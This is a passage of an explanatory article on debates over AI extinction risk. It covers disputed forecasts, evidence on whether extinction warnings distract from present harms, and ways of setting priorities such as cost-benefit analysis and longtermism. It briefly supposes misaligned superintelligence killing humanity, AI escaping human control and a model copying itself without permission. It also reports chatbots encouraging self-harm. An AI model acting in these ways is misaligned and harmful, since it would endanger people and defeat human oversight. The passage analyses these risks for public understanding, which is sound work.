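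*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) soon merged the two statements in its headline by attaching Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and date, although the body of the article reports the statements separately and correctly. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), a *Fortune* headline, turned what Coxon said about other people's beliefs into his own claim about 2030. This changed his meaning less, because he also told CNN that humanity might not be here in five years. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) left the ten-year period out of its headline, which made the figure an undated p(doom).

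The change of date matters because a 10% risk that builds up evenly over the ten years from September 2026 reaches only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. If the danger grows as AI improves, as Hubinger expects, the risk by then is even smaller. Coxon's "could" is compatible with any probability above zero.

Hubinger's figure also combines timing and danger, and he gave neither part separately in his post. If he thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within ten years, and that nothing less could kill everyone, his conditional risk is above 20%. If he is almost sure that it will arrive in that time, the conditional risk could be only slightly more than 10%. Someone who wanted to dispute his figure would first have to ask him how likely he thinks superintelligence is within the ten years.

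Marcus published his reply on 10 September. He expects superintelligence eventually but not soon, doubts that it would lead to extinction even then, and wants more attention given to existing harms and concentrations of power. The table below separates the main claims.

| Claim | Question it answers | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI builders believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Coxon) | None of the three; it is about people's beliefs | Anonymous surveys of staff at several companies, with a probability and a date |
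| The chance is above 10% within ten years (Hubinger) | Timing and danger together | Separate estimates of each, checked against capability trends and alignment results |
| Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence (Hubinger) | Danger | A published plan whose methods keep working on more capable models when outsiders test them |
| Superintelligence is not near (Marcus) | Timing | Whether AI starts to do open-ended research as well as the best people |
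| Superintelligence probably wouldn't kill everyone (Marcus) | Danger | Detailed studies of whether an AI could obtain the weapons and supplies it would need, and whether people could stop it |
| Companies should not decide alone (Coxon) | Priority, and who should set it | Evidence that competition makes companies cut safety work, together with a view about who has the right to decide |
| Present harms deserve more attention (Marcus) | Priority | The size of each harm and the cost of preventing it, together with a view about whose interests come first |

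Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe has some support. Several current and former employees of AI companies publicly agreed with him, and Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the US government for measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. But people who disagreed had less reason to post, and a person can sign such a letter without expecting anyone to die by 2030. Forlini criticized Coxon for giving no documents or specific examples. That is a fair objection to his accusation that the companies are irresponsible, but a weaker one to his account of what colleagues think, because he can report that firsthand.

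Marcus says that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies believe, but that working there does not make anyone an expert on war or on how the outside world works. Even a belief shared by every engineer would be good evidence of danger only if it rested on reasons that other people could examine.

Marcus and Hubinger also disagree less than their exchange suggests. The full title of Marcus's article denies that AI will kill everyone *by 2030*, while Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036 and allows for an almost 90% chance of survival. Their real disagreement is about whether a superintelligence with the wrong goals would, or could, kill all of humanity. Neither when it arrives nor how many people AI harms today can settle that question.

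### Probabilities with no track record

Some critics object to putting any number on existential risk from AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. When the head of alignment science at a leading company says "10%", most people assume the figure was calculated, but it is a personal judgement.

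Gold is right about what many listeners will assume, and expertise in building AI doesn't remove the problem. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers in their survey are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Muehlhauser made the same point in 2014 and cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, which suggested that models and trend analysis tend to do better than expert opinion. Neither method works well for extinction, because there is no series of past extinctions to extrapolate from.

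A warning without a number is still a judgement. Gold writes that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn the public about them. "Serious" could mean one in a thousand or one in two, and his claim rests on the same evidence that Hubinger has. A number at least lets readers see how much two people disagree and whether one of them changes their mind. The objection also applies to low estimates. Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting that superintelligence would be harmless, so Marcus's assurance that people need not worry is also a personal judgement.

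A forecast of human extinction is unusually hard to test. Nobody could check it after an extinction, and survival to September 2036 would barely count against a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then, because that forecast also gave survival a 90% chance. Forecasters can be tested only on events that should come first, such as how fast AI's abilities grow, whether a model tries to copy itself without permission, or whether an alignment method still works on the next generation of systems. Getting these right would not prove that someone's estimate of extinction is accurate, but a forecaster who kept getting them wrong would deserve less trust on extinction too.

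## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Many critics, including Marcus, think that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Researchers can test this claim, called the distraction hypothesis, now because it concerns what people, newspapers, funders and governments do today.

Even if warnings of extinction do draw attention from present harms, extinction is no less likely. If hurricane warnings led a city to neglect its potholes, the hurricane would be just as likely to arrive. The distraction would at most be a reason to give the warnings more carefully.

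### Five claims about attention

"Attention" can mean several things, so the hypothesis is really five claims:

- *Public concern.* People who hear that AI could cause extinction worry less about fraud, bias or lost jobs.
- *News coverage.* Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms.
- *Research money.* Funders pay for work on extinction with money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
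- *Lawmakers' time.* Legislators write rules for future systems and neglect the ones in use.
- *Company conduct.* AI companies use the warnings to avoid fixing, or paying for, the damage their products do now.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, voters might worry as much as ever about deepfakes while their legislature spends the year on superintelligence.

Each claim also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about present harms in 2022 and 300 in 2024. The warnings may still have reduced its coverage, because it might have run 400 without them. Rising attention to present harms therefore can't refute the hypothesis that the warnings draw attention away from them, although it does rule out the idea that the warnings have pushed everything else aside.

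### The case that warnings distract

Soon after the open letter calling for a pause, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to focus on the problems of today. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* agreed in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that the stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

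Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editorial ignored the consequences of being wrong. If extinction is a real possibility, persuading people to stop discussing it could do far more damage than some misplaced attention would. This is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion is harmless.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype, blames the companies. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She thinks they want to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls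 this regulatory capture, which means an industry gaining control of the rules it has to follow.

Others object that the warnings leave out present harms. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that people who see only a choice between apocalypse and redemption will overlook data centres and the use of AI in war. The linguist Emily Bender gives environmental damage and the exploitation of workers as examples, in remarks to the BBC that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

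Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder complaint in an interview with Mills (2026) for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he is worried about "1,000 other things" that are already going to happen. If all the panic is about AI killing everyone, he says, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and more thought about how AI could improve schools and health care.

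Mollick's complaint would be justified even if every warning were sincere and correct, while Gebru's depends on what companies are trying to achieve. None of these critics measures how much attention the warnings have taken from present harms.

### The premises the argument needs

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

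- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that these effects distract from present harms. A supporter of the argument has to show that each effect exists, that the warnings caused it, and that it reduces the attention present harms receive.

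AI attracts heavy investment and its executives are prominent, but it is hard to show that warnings of extinction caused either. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and it probably caused much of the fear too. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. But tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down the dangers of their products, so wealth may explain the influence of AI executives equally well.

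The premise about distraction also assumes that attention to extinction must come at the expense of attention to present harms. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that extinction talk could distract regulators, the public and researchers from those harms. People have limited attention, but the time they spend on extinction might otherwise have gone to sport, celebrity news or AI topics unrelated to harm.

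Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to spend their time removing biased and toxic text from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI. But overall they find little support for the argument that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms. That is a fair verdict on the evidence the argument's supporters have given, but it doesn't show that the warnings have no such effect. One of the paper's seven authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, and that is a reason to look for evidence from other researchers.

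### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, *PNAS*, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

| Study | Date | Participants |
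|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with a short opening text. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

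Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked about *likelihood*, the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

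The next table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. Each effect, which Hoes and Gilardi call β, is a difference in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value is the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

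| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
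| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did.

In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. In the larger Study 3, the rating rose slightly. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. A fall of 0.42 points is therefore unlikely to be typical of Americans, but a much smaller fall is still possible. Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether the effect in Study 2 was stronger in Britain.

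In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both about equally.

### What five headlines can't show

The experiments measured the effect of a single exposure, so they don't rule out that someone who sees stories about extinction every week for years gradually stops noticing stories about bias. The control group had also lived through 2023, when extinction was often in the news, so the experiments compared people who had just read five more headlines with people who hadn't, not with people who had never heard the warnings.

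Concern also differs from attention, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, while a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. Editors, legislators and heads of foundations may respond differently from the ordinary people in the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't settle whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulation from present harms.

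Another study suggests that warnings of extinction may be too weak to draw much public concern away from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans that October to find which messages about AI would make them act, for example by signing a petition. The survey covered 18 messages on six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

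Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Several of the researchers take extinction seriously and work for organisations that campaign on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The scores only compare messages with each other, so the lowest-scoring theme may still persuade some people. The survey also measured persuasion rather than distraction, and a message can get wide news coverage without winning signatures. The survey took place almost a year before the dispute over Coxon's resignation.

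### News coverage and online searches

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 20,935 that described an effect of AI. They then sorted the harmful effects by type.

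Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses and pollution, were the most common type overall. Left-leaning American outlets also wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use. The lead of present harms suggests that warnings of extinction had not taken over the news.

But the totals combine the months before and after the warnings of spring 2023, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms grew more slowly afterwards. They also count articles without measuring how prominent each was, and the sample leaves out paywalled articles. A better test would follow the same outlets through a sudden wave of extinction stories, such as the one in September 2026, and check whether they ran fewer stories than usual about deepfakes or biased software.

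Google searches are a rough measure of public interest. An analysis from late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, compared searches for 14 topics before and after existential risk became prominent that spring. The topics included algorithmic bias, copyright and well-known critics such as Gebru. Average interest rose for 11 and fell for three. Critics who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, though, so interest in present harms might have risen even more without the warnings.

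### Research and its funding

The same 2023 analysis covered grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

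These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but a foundation can take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may reflect plans made before the warnings. A few grants also can't show what happened across the whole field. To test the claim about money properly, researchers would need to know the yearly totals for both kinds of work and what the donors who pay for safety research would have funded instead. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case the donation took no money from research on bias.

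Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Ethics papers were about as common as safety papers at these conferences, although similar numbers of papers don't imply similar budgets.

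Researchers in the two fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two. The 83.1% figure may overstate the division. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, and the calculation seems to have left them out or assigned each of them to one side, because the published percentages fit together only if it used two groups.

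The paper measures co-authorship, not citations, so researchers in each field may still read the other's work. The separation also doesn't show whether one field takes resources from the other, since two groups that never write together may have different funders or compete for the same grants.

### Lawmakers and companies

The record on legislation is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

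That example has become less convincing because California has since passed a law whose incident-reporting rules, like New York's, mainly cover catastrophic risks. The rules probably would not require a company to report a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm. These laws are some of the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis, because legislators decided to make companies report incidents yet left out most of the incidents that actually happen. But lobbying or fear of burdening small companies could also explain the narrow scope, and nobody knows whether legislators would have written a broader law or none without the warnings of extinction.

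International bodies also tend to deal with one kind of harm at a time. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that national laws and existing international work were better suited to problems such as bias. Roytburg and Miller write that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 largely neglects bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't deal with long-term catastrophes. This looks more like a division of labour than one subject driving out the other, although it could leave some harms with no one responsible for them.

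Companies respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google took an image-making feature of its Gemini model offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users during a period when warnings of extinction were common. But a company can fix a fault that damages its reputation and still resist laws that would make it pay for other faults.

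A recent agreement fits part of Gebru's account. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September 2026. Voluntary standards are a form of self-regulation, but the agreement doesn't show that fear of extinction produced them. In the remarks Goodman quotes, Trump spoke of America's lead over its competitors and didn't mention extinction. Companies in many industries prefer voluntary rules anyway. Better evidence would be internal documents or lobbying records in which a company used the danger of extinction to argue against a law on present harms.

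### Does concern about one harm increase concern about the other?

Some people believe the opposite of the distraction hypothesis, that worrying about one danger from AI makes people worry more about the others. For example, someone who reads that AI could escape human control might become more suspicious of the software that screens job applications.

In Study 1 by Hoes and Gilardi, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The effect was smaller in Study 3 and not statistically significant. Increases in the perceived likelihood of immediate harm were not significant in either study that measured it. The evidence that extinction warnings increase concern about present harms is therefore only a little better than the evidence that they reduce it.

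The 2023 search analysis also tried to estimate this effect, after adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk were higher, searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League also tended to be higher, but searches for copyright and AI ethics tended to be lower. For the other ten topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that nothing else drove interest in both existential risk and the other topics, which is doubtful because a single news event can affect both.

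Concern may spread more easily from present harms to extinction than the other way round. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot became news. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time. They hope that public pressure over such cases will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which could also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They acknowledge that governments could instead settle for a small measure such as age limits on chatbots.

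The table gives the state of the evidence on the five claims.

| Warnings of extinction reduce... | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall after people read five headlines | Probably false for brief exposure, untested for years of coverage |
| News coverage of them | Allaham and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental risks the most common type in 2022–2024 | A complete takeover is ruled out up to 2024, but a smaller effect is possible |
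| Research money for them | Some major grants grew in 2023, and safety and ethics produced similar numbers of papers in 2020–2025 | No sign of a collapse, but no test of where the money would otherwise have gone |
| Lawmakers' time for them | The 2023 executive order covered many present harms, but later state reporting rules cover mainly catastrophic ones | Plausible for particular laws, unproven in general |
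| Companies' efforts to fix them | Companies have fixed some embarrassing faults and signed voluntary standards | Unproven, because no evidence links the warnings to what companies failed to do |

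## How to decide which risks come first

"Matters more" can mean at least three things. One harm may be larger in total than another, its victims may have a stronger moral claim to help, or the next dollar or hour of work may achieve more against it.

Each meaning can put a different problem first. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, *Time*, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority, relying on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. If superintelligence has even a 1% chance of causing extinction, its expected harm is far larger. But the families have a special claim on the Dutch government because it wronged them. The best use of the government's next million euros might be something else, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, if that turned out to be cheap and effective.

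People who seem to disagree about priorities may just mean different things by "priority". Geoffrey Hinton has called AI that outsmarts humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", while adding that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes this as a ranking of the two problems, but Hinton's statement ranks them only by size. The severity ratings in the Delphi study also measure size, so they don't show where to spend money.

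### An invented example with a fixed budget

With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The 80 million is an average over possible futures. Everyone dies in one out of 100 of them and nobody dies from this cause in the rest, so 80 million is not the death toll in any single future.

Suppose a foundation has $50 million and two proposals. One would improve emergency care for suicidal chatbot users, with a 95% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths, or an expected 950 deaths prevented. The other is a research project that would slightly lower the chance of extinction. These numbers are invented.

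| The research lowers the chance of extinction by | Expected deaths prevented | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Research |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Emergency care |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Emergency care |

The two proposals are equal when the research lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8.4 million. The result depends on how much the grant changes that risk. The total risk, which people argue about most, isn't in the table.

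The total risk matters if it affects what the grant can achieve. For example, if the research removes one ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths when the risk is 1%, but only 80 when the risk is 0.01%. In that case, the foundation has to estimate both the total risk and the share of it that the research would remove.

Values can change the result too. A foundation that gives three times as much weight to people whom a company has already harmed would need the research to be three times as effective. But estimates of what a research grant achieves could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so for most donors, uncertainty about effectiveness will matter more than this weighting. The exception is the weight they give to future people, because there could be so many of them.

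### The case that counts only people alive today

Extinction would harm living people so much that there is reason to prevent it even without valuing distant generations. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using mostly Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause one in the next decade at about 1.85%.

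They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. A catastrophe that killed five of the world's nine billion people would give each American a 5/9 chance of dying, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
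2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Lowering the risk by only 0.062 points would be enough for it to break even.

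The estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, though. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match everything known about ours, and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That reduction is about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk, which seems modest, but it would be impossible if the true risk over the decade were only 0.05%.

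The result also does not show that AI safety research in particular is worth the money. At most $10 billion of the package goes to AI. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a useful target for anyone proposing such research, but nobody has shown how to check whether a project meets it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats effectiveness more explicitly. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much Americans should pay each year to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. For comparison, they gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. In his basic case, the extinction risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best choice in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every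 year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, that would be more than $4 trillion a year.

Such a huge figure makes it worth asking when the right amount would be nothing. In Jones's model, the answer is roughly when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

- *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove.
- *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives.
- *W* is what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP.

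The basic case has *ξ* at 0.5, *T* at 10 and *W* at 0.6, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of the runs. Someone who takes extinction seriously and cares only about living people can therefore still reasonably oppose a particular spending programme because it wouldn't work.

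Counting only living people can also favour building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. Häggström, who is 58 and would be one of the patients in this comparison, calls this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also warns that his analysis leaves out important factors that anyone choosing when to build superintelligence would need to consider.

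One of these factors is fairness. If only expected life-years mattered, it would be acceptable to take a 97% chance of killing everyone in return for a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. It would also be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live that long. The expected years are the same, but most people would call the second plan monstrous. Anyone who rejects it must consider more than expected life-years when deciding which risks are acceptable.

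### How much future people count

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its best argument starts from the difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first can rebuild, but extinction also prevents every life that would have come later.

If there could be ten trillion future people, research that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million would save 100,000 expected future lives, and research would be the better choice in the last row of the foundation's table. If each future person counted for only a thousandth as much as a living one, those lives would count as 100, and emergency care would again be the better choice. So the choice can depend on how much future people count, even when research lowers the risk only slightly.

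In an early paper, Bostrom used this reasoning to argue for safety over speed. Each year of delay in developing advanced technology prevents some good lives from being lived, but extinction would prevent all future ones. If humanity could otherwise last another billion equally good years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. His 2026 paper differs largely because he counts different people's lives in it.

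Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* offers a good test of whether someone thinks the end of humanity is bad for some reason beyond the deaths of those alive at the time. Suppose people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Nobody dies early or against their will. Readers who still think something has gone badly wrong believe there is such a reason. Those who see nothing wrong can still oppose an extinction that kills eight billion people who want to live, and they don't need longtermism to do so.

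Critics worry about what a government would do if it fully accepted the longtermist argument. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, think the argument would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might cut pensions, medical care and parks, pay scientists high salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, and build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off and trained to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would keep a small role for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, when citizens are willing to pay for them.

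This is a good answer for a democracy, but it doesn't settle the moral question. Voters may be wrong about how much future people count, just as past voters were wrong about how much foreigners or slaves counted. A private donor doesn't need majority support, and may reasonably act on longtermism where a government shouldn't.

### The case for accountability first

In 2025, Müller and Spielkamp set out the opposing view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that future people matter and say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to multiplying a guessed probability by a nearly unlimited number of future lives, because no harm that affects only the present can compete with the result, however badly it wrongs people. They conclude that work on present and future harms can't be complementary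 as long as one side's method guarantees that its own concern comes first.

They also think that a benefit to other people can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. The Dutch tax authority could not excuse itself by showing that it had spent the money it took from innocent families on something more useful. A company whose chatbot harmed a child would still owe the family an answer after donating a billion dollars to alignment research. This argument is convincing about what people owe to those they have wronged, but it is less helpful to a foundation that has wronged nobody and has to choose whom to help.

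Rights can also be a reason to act against extinction risk. A company that exposes eight billion people to a chance of death without asking them may be wronging them now, even if its AI never harms anyone. But every driver also exposes strangers to a small risk, so a theory of rights still needs a limit on acceptable risk, and applying that limit requires estimating probabilities.

Fairness is another reason to put present harms first. Biased software mostly harms people who already have less money and influence, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Cost-benefit analysis can hide this unfairness because it values a life by what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people can pay less. The American calculation avoids this problem by using one value for every citizen, but it doesn't count foreign lives. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that saving foreigners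 matters morally and treat it as an additional reason for the spending.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable ask only how to align it, and forget that governments could decide whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of the executives they quote, but not of everyone who fears extinction. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has called for a ban on superintelligence.

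The other criticism is that researchers may favour dangers that are easy to model, though Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that this possible bias needs empirical research. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could then fail to cooperate against existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though longtermists give it much less attention. If they are right, accountability now also protects the future. But this argument for accountability depends on its future effects, so it needs an estimate of how much accountability would lower the risk.

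### When a small probability is enough

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that critics who dismiss existential risk have misunderstood the burden of proof, which falls more heavily on them. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Courts similarly demand more proof from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake, and with extinction the serious mistake is to dismiss a real danger.

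His example of what can go wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

For AI, Price suggests a comparison with airlines, which have about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. Even the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, which is 12,000 times that limit, so Price's conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the most worried experts.

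Price answers two objections. The first is that probabilities for AI have no track record, and he replies that risk managers often have to rely on judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that deciding which warnings are credible takes expertise, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

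That reply works for the total risk, but not for the effect of a single grant, which might lower the risk by one in a million or much less. A donor who ignores effects that small would refuse each of a thousand grants that lower the risk by one in a million, though together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. It seems better to ask how well grounded an estimate is than how small it is. People sensibly wear seat belts against a small risk, because crash records show that seat belts work.

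Price's rule also has limits as a guide to priorities:

- It tells people not to dismiss a danger, but not how much to spend on it. A small research team might be enough.
- It applies to both sides of some decisions. If advanced AI could prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, delaying it also risks a very large disaster.
- It doesn't compare a possible disaster with harms that are certain.

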